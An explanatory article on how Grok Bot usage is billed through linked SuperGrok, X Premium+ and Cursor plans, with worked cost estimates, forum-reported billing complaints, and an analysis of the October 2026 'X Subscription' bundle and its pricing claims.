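X Premium+ and SuperGrok subscribers get their Grok Bot usage through an account link. At launch, linking gave SuperGrok Heavy subscribers a free Cursor Ultra plan for as long as they kept Heavy, according to Cursor's *Get access with SuperGrok Heavy*. Ultra included Cursor's coding tools as well as Grok Bot.

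Cursor changed the linking rules on 21 August and dropped the free Ultra plan from its guide (Tech Dev Notes). Heavy subscribers who linked under the new rules had to buy Cursor's paid coding plan separately if they wanted it. The next day, Cursor added that linking would not create a second Grok Bot meter (Tech Dev Notes).

Each link joins one Grok account to one Cursor account, and even Cursor's support staff can't remove or transfer it, according to Cursor's *Link SuperGrok for Grok Bot*. Someone with separate work and personal Cursor accounts therefore needs to sign in to the one they want to use before linking.

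In the forum thread *Free Cursor Ultra with Grok*, a SuperGrok Heavy subscriber reported deleting a linked Cursor account, opening a new one with the same email address, and finding that the Grok account was still tied to the deleted one. Cursor's automated support assistant replied that it couldn't release the link or restore the old account. It said a longer-term fix was in progress but had no date for it.

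The link is permanent, but the included usage depends on an active SuperGrok or X Premium+ subscription, which Cursor checks for at each renewal. If the subscriber switches to a different SuperGrok plan, the allowance can take up to 24 hours to change. Usage from earlier in the week still counts after a downgrade, so someone who has already used more than the lower tier allows gets no more included usage until the reset.

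Employees with a seat on their company's self-serve Grok Business plan sign in to Grok Bot with the Grok account that holds the seat. They get the usage of a SuperGrok or SuperGrok Heavy plan, depending on the seat's licence.

### What if someone pays for both Cursor and SuperGrok?

If a user links a Grok account to Cursor, Cursor applies the larger of the two plans' allowances rather than adding them together.

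A programmer who subscribes to Cursor Pro for $20 a month and SuperGrok Plus for $100, then links the two accounts, pays $120 a month before tax. Cursor and xAI bill and renew their subscriptions separately. For Grok Bot, Pro is in the lowest tier and SuperGrok Plus is in the middle one. The programmer gets the middle tier's weekly allowance and nothing extra from Pro.

The $20 still pays for Cursor's coding tools, and the $100 pays for a larger allowance in the Grok chatbot. A person who uses both gets Grok Bot in addition to two subscriptions they already wanted. But someone who wants only Grok Bot could get the same tier from Cursor Pro+ for $60, half the combined price.

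Upgrading from Pro to Pro+ would not increase this programmer's Grok Bot allowance, because SuperGrok Plus, which the programmer already has, is in the same tier as Pro+. A larger allowance would require Cursor Ultra or SuperGrok Heavy. Cancelling SuperGrok Plus would eventually return the programmer to Pro's smaller allowance, but the link would remain.

### What happens when the allowance runs out?

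Grok Bot uses the weekly allowance first. It then uses any referral or promotional credits on the account, as Cursor's staff confirmed in the forum thread *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*. After that, paid on-demand usage starts if the account has it turned on. If on-demand usage is off and no credits are left, Grok Bot stops and shows a message that the user has reached the limit. It becomes available again at the weekly reset.

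Cursor charges for on-demand usage at the models' API rates, the per-token prices for using a model directly. It bills for this usage itself, even when the weekly allowance comes from a SuperGrok or X plan, so a SuperGrok subscriber can receive a bill from Cursor without having a Cursor plan.

Subscribers can set a monthly limit on this spending, which appears as "On-demand monthly limit" in Grok Bot's settings and "Monthly Limit" on Cursor's website. The limit covers the whole account, including on-demand usage for coding, and Cursor offers no separate limit for Grok Bot.

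Suppose a Cursor Pro subscriber has $25 in referral credits and a $50 monthly spending limit, and uses up the weekly allowance on a Thursday. Further Grok Bot use draws on the credits first, then incurs on-demand charges. If those charges reach $50 on Saturday, Grok Bot stops until the weekly allowance resets on Monday. The monthly limit does not reset then, so if the new allowance also runs out before the billing month ends, Grok Bot stops again unless the subscriber raises the limit. If the subscriber had already spent $30 of the $50 on coding, only $20 would have been left for Grok Bot that month.

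The final charge can also exceed the limit. If a Bot is already working when the account reaches the limit, Cursor lets it finish its run before blocking further on-demand usage. This avoids leaving a job half done, but Cursor does not say how far over the limit a run can go. A subscriber with a strict budget may therefore want to set the limit somewhat below the most they are willing to pay.

A limit of $0 prevents paid on-demand charges but does not protect credits. In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, a staff member first recommended the $0 setting as a complete safeguard, then said the only reliable way to save credits was to watch the weekly meter and pause the Bot when the meter was close to 100%. Some subscribers, however, report losing credits while they still had weekly usage left (*Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool*).

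According to Cursor's *Subscribe from the iOS app*, Apple collects the subscription fee for legacy Cursor plans bought in the iPhone app, but not the charges for on-demand usage. Subscribers who want on-demand usage must therefore add a payment card and set a limit on Cursor's website.

### Why a team can keep spending by default

On legacy Teams plans, on-demand usage is on by default. When a member's included usage runs out, that member's Bots keep working and Cursor bills the company afterwards for the extra usage, unless an administrator has turned on-demand usage off or the team has reached a team-wide limit set by an administrator.

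This default suits a company that doesn't want its work interrupted, but it lets people who may never see the bill run up charges. For example, a recruiter who sets up an hourly routine might use up the seat's allowance without knowing that each later run costs the company money. Members of a self-serve team don't have to ask an administrator for access, so a company could start incurring these charges before anyone has decided how much to spend.

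Members of these teams can also link a personal SuperGrok account. As with individual plans, Grok Bot applies the larger allowance. If an administrator removes the member's seat, only the personal allowance remains. Cursor does not allow personal SuperGrok links on Enterprise seats or on older Teams plans that still count requests. In both cases, Grok Bot usage depends on the company's contract.

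### Two kinds of free trial

Cursor's own trial is a usage credit that lasts up to seven days, though one large task may use it all. Cursor does not replace credit a Bot has spent, even if the result is disappointing. It asks users to report runs that fail with an error as bugs. It advises starting with a small, well-defined task and checking the meter before trying a bigger one.

This trial never turns into a paid plan, so when it ends, the user has to buy or link an eligible subscription to continue. Someone on a free account can cancel early, but they immediately lose the remaining credit and can't claim the trial again. There is little reason to cancel, since letting the trial run out costs nothing.

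Apple's trial is an introductory offer for a subscription in the iPhone app, and it becomes a paid subscription unless the user cancels through their Apple account before it ends. Cursor can't cancel it for them or refund the charge. The Android app has no in-app trial.

People with an eligible plan don't need another subscription or either trial to use Grok Bot on a phone. Their access carries over when they sign in with the Cursor account they use on a computer, according to Cursor's *Subscribe from the mobile app*. The phone and the computer share the same weekly allowance.

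### Can a subscriber get a refund?

Refunds depend on which company sold the subscription. Cursor handles legacy plans bought on its website, xAI handles SuperGrok, and X handles X Premium+. Apple and Google handle purchases in their app stores. The programmer with Cursor Pro and SuperGrok Plus would have to apply to two companies under two sets of rules.

Cursor may refund the latest payment on its own individual plans if the charge is no more than 14 days old and the customer has not used the subscription during that billing period (Cursor's *Refunds*). Running a Bot probably counts as use, so someone who buys Cursor Pro just to try Grok Bot could become ineligible for a refund after one job. The free trial is a safer way to find out whether Grok Bot is useful. Cursor says its policy does not limit customers' rights under consumer protection law.

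Cursor doesn't refund on-demand usage that a Bot has used. It also doesn't give partial refunds to subscribers who downgrade partway through a billing period after using their plan.

Cursor is more generous with upgrades. If a Pro subscriber moves to Pro+ with some included usage left, Cursor takes a matching share of the old payment off the new price. The discount depends on the unused usage, not the number of days remaining. A subscriber who uses everything by the second day of the month and then upgrades pays the full price of the new plan.

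### Referral rewards

Cursor's original referral programme gave new customers half off their first month of Pro, Pro+ or Ultra. The referrer received $25 in usage credit for each new customer who bought a plan, up to ten times per cycle, or $250 (Cursor staff, *Cursor Referral Program*). The credits paid only for extra usage, not the subscription. Cursor has since closed the programme and has not announced plans to bring it back, but people keep the credits they earned (*Question About the Referral Program*).

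Under Grok Bot's newer referral programme, a subscriber on The X Subscription who invites a friend can earn a usage reset instead of a credit with a fixed dollar value. If a reset restores the full weekly allowance, it is worth most to someone on an expensive plan who has just used everything up, and very little to someone who has barely started the week.

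## How much work does the allowance buy in practice?

Cursor doesn't publish the size of its Grok Bot allowances, so the best evidence comes from figures subscribers posted on its forum. One subscriber's figures imply that Cursor Pro included about $200 of model use a week, and another's imply roughly $620 for Ultra. Both estimates use list prices, the published rates for using a model directly, and are many times what the plans cost. Even so, subscribers on $200 and $300 plans used most of a week's allowance within three days. These cases all involve the separate plans sold before 12 October 2026. SpaceXSI cut Grok Bot usage late that month, so the same plans may now include less.

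### What three subscribers used

After using Grok Bot for a day, a Cursor Pro subscriber found $69.94 of usage on Cursor's dashboard, labelled "Included in Pro", while Grok Bot's weekly meter stood at 35%. In *Is Grok Bot usage separate from Cursor plan?*, the subscriber worked out that the full allowance must be about $200 a week and asked whether Grok Bot had used up the plan's $20 monthly budget for other companies' models. A staff member replied that it hadn't and that the percentage meter was the accurate indicator of Grok Bot usage, but didn't confirm or correct the $200 figure.

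The Ultra subscriber who started *Grok Bot Ultra users* had used 65% of the weekly allowance by the end of the first day, 84% by the end of the second and 99% by the end of the third. Cursor's support team gave these figures and said most of the usage came from ordinary Grok Bot work, with a smaller share from automations. The subscriber, an independent software developer, considered this moderate use. The account's usage export showed about 284 million tokens for the second and third days alone.

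In the same thread, a SuperGrok Heavy subscriber reported using 70% of the Grok Bot allowance in two and a half days. The subscriber's several Bots passed their coding work to Grok Build, the company's coding agent. That work counted against a separate SuperGrok allowance and had used only 6% of it.

| Plan | Monthly price | Grok Bot allowance used | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Pro | $20 | 35% | 1 day |
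| Cursor Ultra | $200 | 99% | 3 days |
| SuperGrok Heavy | $300 | 70% | 2.5 days |

These three individual cases may not be typical, because people who run out of usage have more reason to post about it than people who don't, and two of the cases come from a thread about running out. One lighter user, who complained about a different billing problem, had tested Grok Bot for about two days and had never used more than about 5% of a week's allowance.

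### Why long conversations cost more

About 84% of the Ultra subscriber's tokens were cache reads, which are tokens the seller has recently processed and whose stored results it reuses. The seller stores these results because the model has to process the whole conversation again at each step.

SpaceXSI's *Release Notes* (2026) list Grok 4.6 at $2 per million input tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Re-reading a passage from the cache therefore costs a quarter as much as reading it the first time, but in a long conversation the model may re-read it dozens of times.

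If each turn adds 1,500 new tokens and the model re-reads everything before them from the cache, one conversation of 100 turns costs about six times as much as ten conversations of ten turns with the same total amount of new text. This estimate excludes the cost of the model's output.

| | One conversation of 100 turns | Ten conversations of 10 turns |
|---|---|---|
| New tokens | 150,000 | 150,000 |
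| Cost of new tokens | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| Cache reads | 7,425,000 | 675,000 |
| Cost of cache reads | $3.71 | $0.34 |
| Total | $4.01 | $0.64 |

The difference comes from the cache reads, which grow by 1,500 tokens each turn. The model re-reads 1,500 tokens on the second turn and 148,500 on the hundredth. The first turn costs $0.003 and the hundredth about $0.077, roughly 26 times as much. Doubling a conversation from 50 turns to 100 raises its total cost almost fourfold, from $1.07 to $4.01.

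Costs rise further in very long conversations because SpaceXSI doubles its prices for requests above 200,000 tokens. In this example, a conversation would reach that point on its 134th turn. Agent steps lengthen a conversation just as messages do, so a user who has typed only a few requests may already have a very long one.

The real difference may be smaller because this comparison leaves out output, which costs the same whether the turns are in one conversation or ten. Compaction, in which software replaces a long conversation with a shorter version, would also reduce the re-reading. SpaceXSI has offered compaction to outside developers since May, and the SuperGrok Heavy subscriber wanted more control over it in Grok Bot.

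The Ultra subscriber's 84% doesn't by itself show that the conversations were long-running, though Cursor's staff took it as a sign that they were. In the example above, cache reads make up 82% of the input in the ten-turn conversations and 98% in the hundred-turn one, so 84% is closer to what short conversations would produce. A long conversation could still produce it if the user left long gaps between messages, because sellers keep cached text only for a limited time. After that, the model must process the old text again at full price.

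### What is a week's allowance worth?

The Ultra subscriber's figures give a rough dollar value for the allowance. Of the 284 million tokens, about 239 million were cache reads, which would cost $119 at Grok 4.6's list price. The other 45 million would cost at least $91, for a total of at least $210. Over those two days, the meter rose 34 percentage points, from 65% to 99%. If 34% of the allowance was worth $210, the whole allowance was worth about $620 a week.

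On that estimate, the subscriber used about $400 worth of Grok Bot on the first day, twice the plan's monthly price. Shorter conversations could have saved only part of the cost. Even with no cache reads, the second and third days would have cost $91 at list prices, or 43% of the total.

The $620 figure assumes that all the work ran on Grok 4.6 at standard speed, that no request passed 200,000 tokens and that none of the tokens were output. Each assumption keeps the estimate low. For example, output costs three times as much as new input.

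Other models were probably involved. Users in *Grok Bot draining Cursor credit pool* saw their Bots using Anthropic's Claude Opus and a fast version of Grok 4.6. One reported using 52 million Claude Opus tokens with the weekly meter at 38%. Cursor's staff explained that Grok Bot's servers determine which models are used, so subscribers can see ones they never selected. SpaceXSI charges twice the standard rate for the fast version of the later Grok 4.7. If all the Ultra subscriber's work had run on a fast model at double the price, the estimate would be $1,240 a week.

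The estimate could also be too high if some of the 284 million tokens never counted against the weekly allowance. Several subscribers suspected this was happening on their accounts.

The $200 estimate for Pro is simpler because the dollar figure came from Cursor's dashboard, so it should already reflect the models in use. But it assumes that the meter rises in proportion to the dollar figure. At an average of 4.33 weeks a month, the two estimates compare with the plan prices as follows.

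| | Cursor Pro | Cursor Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly price | $20 | $200 |
| Estimated weekly allowance at list prices | $200 | $620 |
| Estimated monthly allowance at list prices | $870 | $2,700 |
| Allowance as a multiple of the plan price | 43 | 13 |

If both estimates are about right, Ultra included only three times as much Grok Bot usage as Pro for ten times the price. Pro would then have been much better value for anyone whose work fitted within its allowance. The comparison is uncertain because it relies on one subscriber per plan and the Ultra estimate is probably too low. Still, it doesn't suggest that the 20-to-1 ratio Cursor's staff mentioned for coding also applies to Grok Bot. That ratio would require an Ultra allowance worth $4,000 a week, more than six times the estimate.

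The entry price fell 90%, from $200 to $20, but the allowance may have shrunk by less. On these figures, a buyer who moved from Ultra to Pro gave up about two thirds of the usage.

The $870 of usage in the $20 plan is valued at list prices, not at what it costs SpaceX to provide, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean a loss of that size. List prices are what outside developers pay, and they may include a large profit margin or, if the company is trying to win customers, none at all. SpaceX runs Grok in its own data centres, where the cost of an extra request depends on electricity, chips and how busy those chips already are. When a Bot uses Claude Opus, SpaceX has to pay Anthropic, at a rate SpaceX hasn't disclosed. It also pays for each user's cloud computer, which token prices don't cover.

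Most subscribers may also use much less than their full allowance. A Pro subscriber who used 5% of it each week would get about $43 of Grok Bot a month at list prices, far below $870 but still more than twice the plan's price.

Large gaps between subscription prices and list prices aren't unusual. TechSpot's *Grok Bot users accuse xAI of an "indirect rug pull"* (2026) cites a June analysis in which full use of OpenAI's $200 ChatGPT Pro plan could cost $14,000 at list prices. That is 70 times the subscription price, a wider gap than in either Cursor estimate.

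### How to make the allowance last

Cursor's staff first advised the Ultra subscriber to start fresh conversations, but several people in the thread didn't know that a Bot could have more than one conversation. Grok Bot looks like a messaging app, and users had assumed that each Bot was a single long chat, as with a human colleague. One believed that only new messages counted towards usage, however long the chat was.

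The advice could save a lot of usage, but even people who knew about the feature had trouble finding it. One user described a plus button at the bottom left of the window. Another found that the button there only attached files or taught the Bot a task, and learned that the right one was at the top. A third recommended creating a new group chat with a single Bot for every task, but called this "daft" and asked for a button to clear the chat.

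Starting a new chat may mean repeating details from the old one, so it makes most sense when the next task has little to do with the last. Deleting old conversations tidies the list but doesn't save any usage.

Cursor's staff also recommended running routines hourly or a few times a day, since by their count a routine set for every few minutes runs about 100 times a day. Even hourly may be too often, given SpaceXAI's own warning about hourly routines. The staff also suggested giving recurring jobs to a separate Bot, so that each run doesn't re-read the user's main chat.

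For programming, the advice was to let Grok Bot coordinate while Cursor's cloud agents write the code. Those agents draw on the regular Cursor plan. Grok Bot starts each agent with the account's default cloud-agent model unless the user names a model, according to a staff reply in *Query about Grok Bot Cursor Agent Usage and Model Selection*.

That default matters on Pro because the plan includes only $20 a month for other companies' models. If the default is one of those models, handing over a big coding job could use up that $20 while most of the Grok Bot allowance remains. A subscriber can avoid this by choosing Grok or one of Cursor's own models, which have a separate allowance.

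Coordination can also use more of the allowance than the staff suggested when they called it "light". The SuperGrok Heavy subscriber was already handing coding to another product and still used 70% of the Grok Bot allowance in two and a half days. The subscriber admitted to using Grok Bot inefficiently on the first day, so better habits might have made the allowance last longer.

The rest of the advice matched Cursor's tips for the free trial, except for an added suggestion that users can ask a Bot to review its own usage, though that request also uses some of the allowance.

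### Charges that subscribers didn't expect

Work becomes much more expensive once the allowance runs out and on-demand charges begin. On the $200 estimate, a second week's worth of work would cost a Pro subscriber about $200, which is ten times the monthly price of Pro and the same as a month of Ultra.

In *Grok Bot gives no warning before weekly usage spills into paid On-Demand*, one subscriber described using Grok Bot until the meter reached 100% and seeing no prominent notice that further work would cost money. The subscriber discovered the charges only after checking Cursor's dashboard, which combined all on-demand usage and didn't show how much came from Grok Bot.

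A staff member replied that Grok Bot was "working as intended" and forwarded two feature requests, for a warning and a breakdown by product, with no date for either. The charges followed Cursor's published rules because the subscriber had enabled on-demand usage, but someone could easily have enabled it for coding before Grok Bot existed.

Cursor added to the confusion by describing the Grok Bot allowance as "separate from your Cursor usage" in a marketing email to Pro subscribers. The staff member explained that the allowance was separate only until it ran out.

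Another subscriber reported that their scheduled coding jobs stopped until the end of the month after Grok Bot used up both the allowance for other companies' models and the on-demand budget, even though the jobs ran only on Cursor's own models. Cursor had no setting to stop Grok Bot from using a particular allowance.

The most serious complaint came from a subscriber with $275 in credits, which Grok Bot should not have used until the weekly allowance ran out. The subscriber gave some Bots long tasks over a weekend, and by the end of Saturday about $100 of the credits was gone, although part of the weekly allowance remained. By the time the allowance meter reached 100%, all the credits were gone. The balance stopped falling whenever the subscriber stopped the Bots.

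Cursor first said that the weekly allowance had run out and the credits were paying for further work, as intended. A staff member wrote that this was not a metering error. The subscriber objected that the credits had started falling long before the meter reached 100%, and the staff member then accepted that the explanation was wrong.

The second explanation was that regular Cursor products, such as cloud agents, can use credits directly. The subscriber replied that they hadn't used Cursor at all while trying Grok Bot. The explanation was also hard to reconcile with the staff member's first reply, which had ruled out cloud agents. The subscriber suspected that helper agents running on Claude models weren't covered by the weekly allowance. That would fit the models on the dashboard, but Cursor didn't confirm it.

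At least three other people in the two threads reported something similar, one of them with the weekly meter at only 30%. The staff member's retraction makes a billing fault more plausible than users misreading a confusing dashboard. One user later wrote that Cursor had fixed the problem a few days earlier. The subscriber with the $275 complaint replied that the credits had not come back, and cancelled the plan. Cursor's staff offered to have a person review the account but didn't explain in the thread what had happened to the money.

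Extra usage is prepaid on the newer plans, so subscribers can't run up an unexpected bill in the same way unless they turn on Cursor's Auto Top-up option, which buys more credit automatically.

### Resets, efficiency gains and the November complaints

SpaceXAI made some early attempts to make the allowances last longer. At the end of August, Musk promised automatic token optimisation for Grok Bot, according to Basenor's *Grok Bot Is Getting Cheaper*, but gave no percentage or technical details. SpaceXAI then reset subscribers' usage shortly before Labour Day, 7 September, which helped people who had already used most of that week's allowance but didn't make later allowances larger. iPhone in Canada reported that the company had also been making Grok Bot "a lot more efficient lately", again without figures.

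Basenor also expected efficiency improvements from Grok 4.7, which SpaceXAI released to developers on 21 September. Its list prices were the same as Grok 4.6's, so any saving for Grok Bot would have to come from using fewer tokens per job. SpaceXAI's release note did not compare the two models on that measure.

By late October, subscribers were running out faster. TechRadar's *Elon Musk says Grok Bot was throttled because costs were ‘unsustainably high’* recounts that one told Musk on X that they had reached 100% four days before the reset, though they normally never did. Musk replied on 1 November that the cost of serving Grok Bot had been "unsustainably high relative to revenue". He gave no figures for cost or revenue, so the reply doesn't show how much a subscriber's usage costs the company.

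Other users' reports give a rough idea of the size of the cut. One said the usage cap had halved, and another calculated that Grok Bot was now three times as expensive for the same work. A third user's usage went from 56% to 100% in an hour, according to TechSpot. Some were angry that the company hadn't warned them. These accounts are as self-selected as the earlier ones, and TechSpot couldn't establish whether the cut affected every plan or only the cheapest.

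Halving the allowance would reduce the estimates to about $100 a week for Pro and $310 for Ultra, if the cut applied equally to the older Cursor plans. If the same work tripled in price, the estimates would fall to about $67 and $207. A Pro subscriber who used the full allowance would then still get about $290 worth of Grok Bot a month at list prices for $20. But the Ultra subscriber who used 65% of the allowance on the first day would have run out that same day.

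## What did The X Subscription change in October 2026?

On 12 October 2026, SpaceXSI began selling Grok, Grok Bot, Cursor and X Premium together as The X Subscription. The price of the cheapest plan with Grok Bot rose from $20 to $30 a month for new individual customers and fell from $40 to $30 a seat for new teams. Grok Bot now shares a weekly allowance with Cursor and the Grok apps instead of having its own.

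### The five plans

SpaceXSI opened the plans to new customers on the day of the announcement and extended them worldwide over the following days. An annual subscription costs the same as ten monthly payments.

| Plan | Monthly price | Annual price | Weekly usage | Grok Bot | Other companies' models in Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | – | Limited | No | No |
| Plus | $8 | $80 | Base amount | No | No |
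| Premium | $30 | $300 | 4 times Plus | Yes | At extra cost |
| Super | $100 | $1,000 | 15 times Plus | Yes | At extra cost |
| Ultra | $200 | $2,000 | 50 times Plus | Yes | At extra cost |

Plus gives subscribers limited access to Cursor. According to Cursor's *Models & Pricing*, they can use only Grok and Cursor's own Composer model, at medium effort and without the fast versions. They can't start cloud agents or use their own keys for other companies' models. On X, they get a checkmark, tools for creators and fewer ads.

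Premium adds Grok Bot, cloud agents, code hosting and automated code review, and removes ads from most of X. The two more expensive plans mainly offer more usage. Super subscribers also get priority at busy times, and Ultra subscribers get the earliest access to new products and models.

### Can a new customer still buy Cursor Pro for $20?

New customers generally can no longer buy Cursor's Pro plan. DevTools Review's *Cursor Pricing 2026* (2026) still listed Pro at $20 in its last price check, on 6 September. In late November, Cursor's pricing page listed only the new plans, and its documentation described Pro as a legacy plan that continues "for existing customers".

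There may be an exception for people who already had a free Cursor account. In its Grok Bot billing guide, Cursor tells users whose trial has expired that they can upgrade a legacy account to Pro. Cursor lists its old free plan, Hobby, as a legacy plan, so someone who signed up before October might still be able to pay $20. Anyone without an account has to start at $30 a month, or $25 a month if they pay for a year upfront.

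For the extra $10, subscribers get the paid Grok features and X benefits that Cursor Pro didn't include. Someone who wants only an assistant to sort their inbox pays 50% more for it.

### One pool for Grok Bot, coding and chat

A Cursor Pro subscriber has one weekly allowance for Grok Bot and two monthly ones for coding. On The X Subscription, a single weekly pool covers Grok Bot, Cursor's coding agents, and Grok's chat, voice and image tools. Each product and model uses up the pool at a different rate. The change was bigger for Cursor subscribers than for Grok subscribers, whose plans had already moved to one weekly pool for the Grok apps in June, according to the software vendor CloudZero.

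Suppose that each working day, a programmer on Premium uses 12% of the pool on coding and a few Bots use another 3%. By Friday evening, a quarter of the pool is left. The next week, the programmer is also hiring, and the Bots use 30% a day on Monday and Tuesday to research candidates.

| End of day | Used by Bots so far | Used by coding so far | Left in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 30% | 12% | 58% |
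| Tuesday | 60% | 24% | 16% |
| Wednesday | 63% | 36% | 1% |

On Thursday morning, the pool runs out and the coding agents stop, even though the programmer has coded no more than usual. On Cursor Pro, the research would have used only the Grok Bot allowance, leaving the coding allowances for the rest of the week.

Letting cloud agents write the code, as Cursor earlier advised, no longer avoids this problem, because those agents now use the same pool. Programmers also can't save most of a month's coding usage for one busy week.

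The shared pool suits people who mostly use one product. Someone who never writes code can use the whole pool on Grok Bot, and a programmer can give the Bots more work in a week when they have little coding to do.

### Paying for more in advance

When the pool runs out, a subscriber can wait for the weekly reset, upgrade, or buy credit. The programmer in the example needs 129% of Premium's pool to finish the week. The same work would take about 34% of Super's pool, but Super costs $70 more a month. Buying credit for the extra 29% could be cheaper, but the programmer can't tell in advance because SpaceXSI doesn't publish the size of the pool.

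Credit pays for extra usage at per-token rates. For Grok at standard speed, those rates match Grok 4.6's list prices, so $20 of credit would cover about five conversations like the earlier 100-turn example, not counting output tokens.

Subscribers can set a monthly limit on extra usage, which applies no matter how much credit they have. Cursor does not refund spent credit. Other refunds on The X Subscription follow SpaceXSI's rules.

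### Which plan gives the most usage for the money?

If one unit is the weekly usage in Plus, Premium has 4 units, Super 15 and Ultra 50. Dividing each plan's units by its monthly price gives the following.

| Plan | Units a week | Units per dollar of monthly price | Units per extra dollar, compared with the next cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plus | 1 | 0.13 | – |
| Premium | 4 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
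| Super | 15 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Ultra | 50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |

The first three plans offer similar usage per dollar, while Ultra offers almost twice as much as Premium. Moving from Super to Ultra doubles the price and more than triples the usage, but that helps only people who would use the extra. Someone who needs 5 units a week pays $40 per unit used on Ultra and $20 on Super.

*SpaceX放大招* (2026), a launch report from the Chinese technology site IT之家, puts Ultra at 20 times Plus, while SpaceXSI's announcement and Cursor's November pages all put it at 50 times. At 20 times, Ultra would be the worst value of the four plans, at 0.10 units per dollar. The reason for the difference is unclear, though Cursor's staff had also given 20 as the ratio between the old Ultra and Pro plans for coding.

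Each plan's allowance is a multiple of a base amount, so SpaceXSI can shrink every plan by lowering the base, without changing the pricing page. The company cut Grok Bot usage about two weeks after the launch, and the published multiples were still 4, 15 and 50 in late November.

### Does Premium replace $90 of subscriptions?

SpaceXSI describes Premium as having the benefits of SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+, "previously $90/month combined". SuperGrok cost $30, Cursor Pro cost $20, and Tech.co's *Elon Musk Hikes X Premium+ Plan Following Grok 3 Release* lists X Premium+ at $40, which does add up to $90.

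But few people had a reason to pay for all three. According to eesel AI's *xAI pricing explained*, X Premium+ already included SuperGrok, so a buyer could get the same products for $60. The saving depends on which plans the customer had before.

| Previous plans | Previous monthly price | Change on moving to Premium |
|---|---|---|
| SuperGrok, Cursor Pro and X Premium+ | $90 | $60 less |
| Cursor Pro and X Premium+ | $60 | $30 less |
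| SuperGrok and Cursor Pro | $50 | $20 less |
| X Premium+ | $40 | $10 less |
| SuperGrok | $30 | No change |
| Cursor Pro | $20 | $10 more |

Premium is therefore a good deal for someone who uses X, Grok and Cursor, though they would realistically save closer to $30 than $60. SuperGrok subscribers get Cursor and the X benefits for the same price, and only Cursor Pro subscribers pay more.

The comparison also leaves out other companies' models. Cursor Pro includes $20 a month for models such as Claude and GPT, and Premium includes nothing for them.

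### Do the new plans give more usage per dollar than the old ones?

SpaceXSI also claimed that each new tier "provides more usage-per-dollar than the plan it replaces". It promised at least twice as much coding usage with its own models as the comparable Cursor plan. If Premium replaces Cursor Pro, the price rises by half and the coding usage at least doubles, so a programmer who uses only those models gets at least a third more usage per dollar. Ultra still costs $200, so that programmer would get at least twice as much usage per dollar on it.

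Cursor had already doubled the included usage of its own models on the old plans, with no end date, according to a staff reply in the forum thread *Now Available 2x Included Usage*. SpaceXSI doesn't specify whether it measured that comparison from before or after the increase. If it measured from before, Premium might include no more coding usage than Pro had by October.

The claim is harder to defend for someone who uses both coding agents and Grok Bot. The old plan included a monthly allowance *C* for coding with Cursor's own models and a separate monthly allowance *B* for Grok Bot. The new plan has one pool for both, worth at least 2*C*. Premium costs 1.5 times as much as Pro, so at the promised minimum, usage per dollar rises only if *C* + *B* is less than 2*C* ÷ 1.5, which means *B* must be less than a third of *C*.

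Based on one subscriber's figures, Pro's Grok Bot allowance was worth about $870 a month at list prices. The coding allowance would then have to be worth more than $2,600 a month, which seems unlikely on a $20 plan. The estimate is rough, and SpaceXSI may have provided more than the promised minimum. Still, a Pro subscriber who regularly used up both allowances probably gets less per dollar on Premium.

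SuperGrok Heavy subscribers are more likely to benefit. If they move to Ultra, their monthly bill falls from $300 to $200, so they would get more usage per dollar as long as their total usage fell by less than a third. SuperGrok and SuperGrok Plus cost the same as Premium and Super, so for those subscribers the claim depends entirely on allowances that SpaceXSI hasn't published.

### Claude, GPT and Gemini cost extra

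The claim is false for programmers who mainly use other companies' models in Cursor. The old plans included a monthly budget for those models: $20 on Pro, $70 on Pro+ and $400 on Ultra. On the new plans, subscribers pay full list price from the first request, using prepaid credit. Someone who used the whole budget and now buys the same amount on Premium would pay $50 a month instead of $20 on Pro, $100 instead of $60 on Pro+, or $430 instead of $200 on Ultra.

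Individual subscribers on Premium and above can still use the weekly pool when they let Cursor choose the model in its cheapest automatic mode. Cursor counts those requests as use of its own models, whichever model it picks.

When SpaceX bought Cursor in August, neither company had promised to treat rival models equally. Subscribers can still use those models under the October plans, but they have a strong financial reason to choose Grok or Composer. A programmer with half the weekly pool left can use Grok at no extra charge but pays for every request sent directly to Claude.

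### Team seats cost the same as individual plans

Companies can buy Premium, Super and Ultra seats at the same prices as individuals and mix them within one team. The names can confuse existing customers because "Premium" used to mean the $120 seat and now means the $30 one. A Standard seat had cost $40 a month, or $32 on an annual plan (Cursor, 2026), so the $30 seat saves little for a company that was already paying annually.

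SpaceXSI advertises three times the coding usage of the older team plans. At $30 instead of $40, that would be four times as much per dollar. The claim is more convincing for teams than for individuals because, on the old team plans, Grok Bot already drew on the seat's allowance, so teams don't lose a separate Grok Bot allowance by moving to a shared pool. However, they do lose their included usage of other companies' models.

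Each seat has its own weekly pool, and colleagues can't share unused portions. If a recruiter's Bots use up their pool by Wednesday, the company can't give them the unused half of an accountant's pool. Only Enterprise customers get a pool for the whole organisation.

The team does share a balance of prepaid credit. Administrators control it and can limit spending for the whole team and for each member. Extra usage stops when the credit runs out, unless an administrator has turned on automatic top-ups. On the old team plans, extra usage continues by default.

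Teams usually pay $0.25 per million tokens on top of the list price for other companies' models, even if they use their own API keys. Individuals don't pay this charge, and Cursor exempts some of the cheapest models.

### Keep the old plan or switch?

Existing subscribers can keep their plan, price and features. If they switch, SpaceXSI refunds the unused part of their old subscription. It gradually introduced the option to switch in subscribers' billing settings, with limited-time offers for those who did. Existing teams can also stay on the old terms and keep adding $40 and $120 seats.

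Switching ends the account-link arrangement for Grok Bot, so a former SuperGrok subscriber draws on the shared pool instead. It also ends the separate coding allowances. Someone who uses Claude heavily in Cursor, or who uses up both the coding and Grok Bot allowances, has good reason to stay. People who pay for both X Premium+ and Cursor have more to gain from switching.

In the forum thread *Discussion*, a Cursor staff member said that customers who left the company's older request-based plans could not return to them, and would not promise that the old pricing would last forever. Those answers don't cover the October switch, but a subscriber who values an old plan should check whether they can return before giving it up.

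### Reception and prices at the end of 2026

Early coverage focused on the combination of products. Moon (2026) reported it for Engadget the day after the launch, in *X bundles Premium, Grok and Cursor under a single monthly subscription*. Smith (2026), in *One Bill for Grok, Cursor, and X*, interpreted the bundle as an attempt by SpaceX to become the "single line item" for a customer's coding tool, chatbot and social media account.

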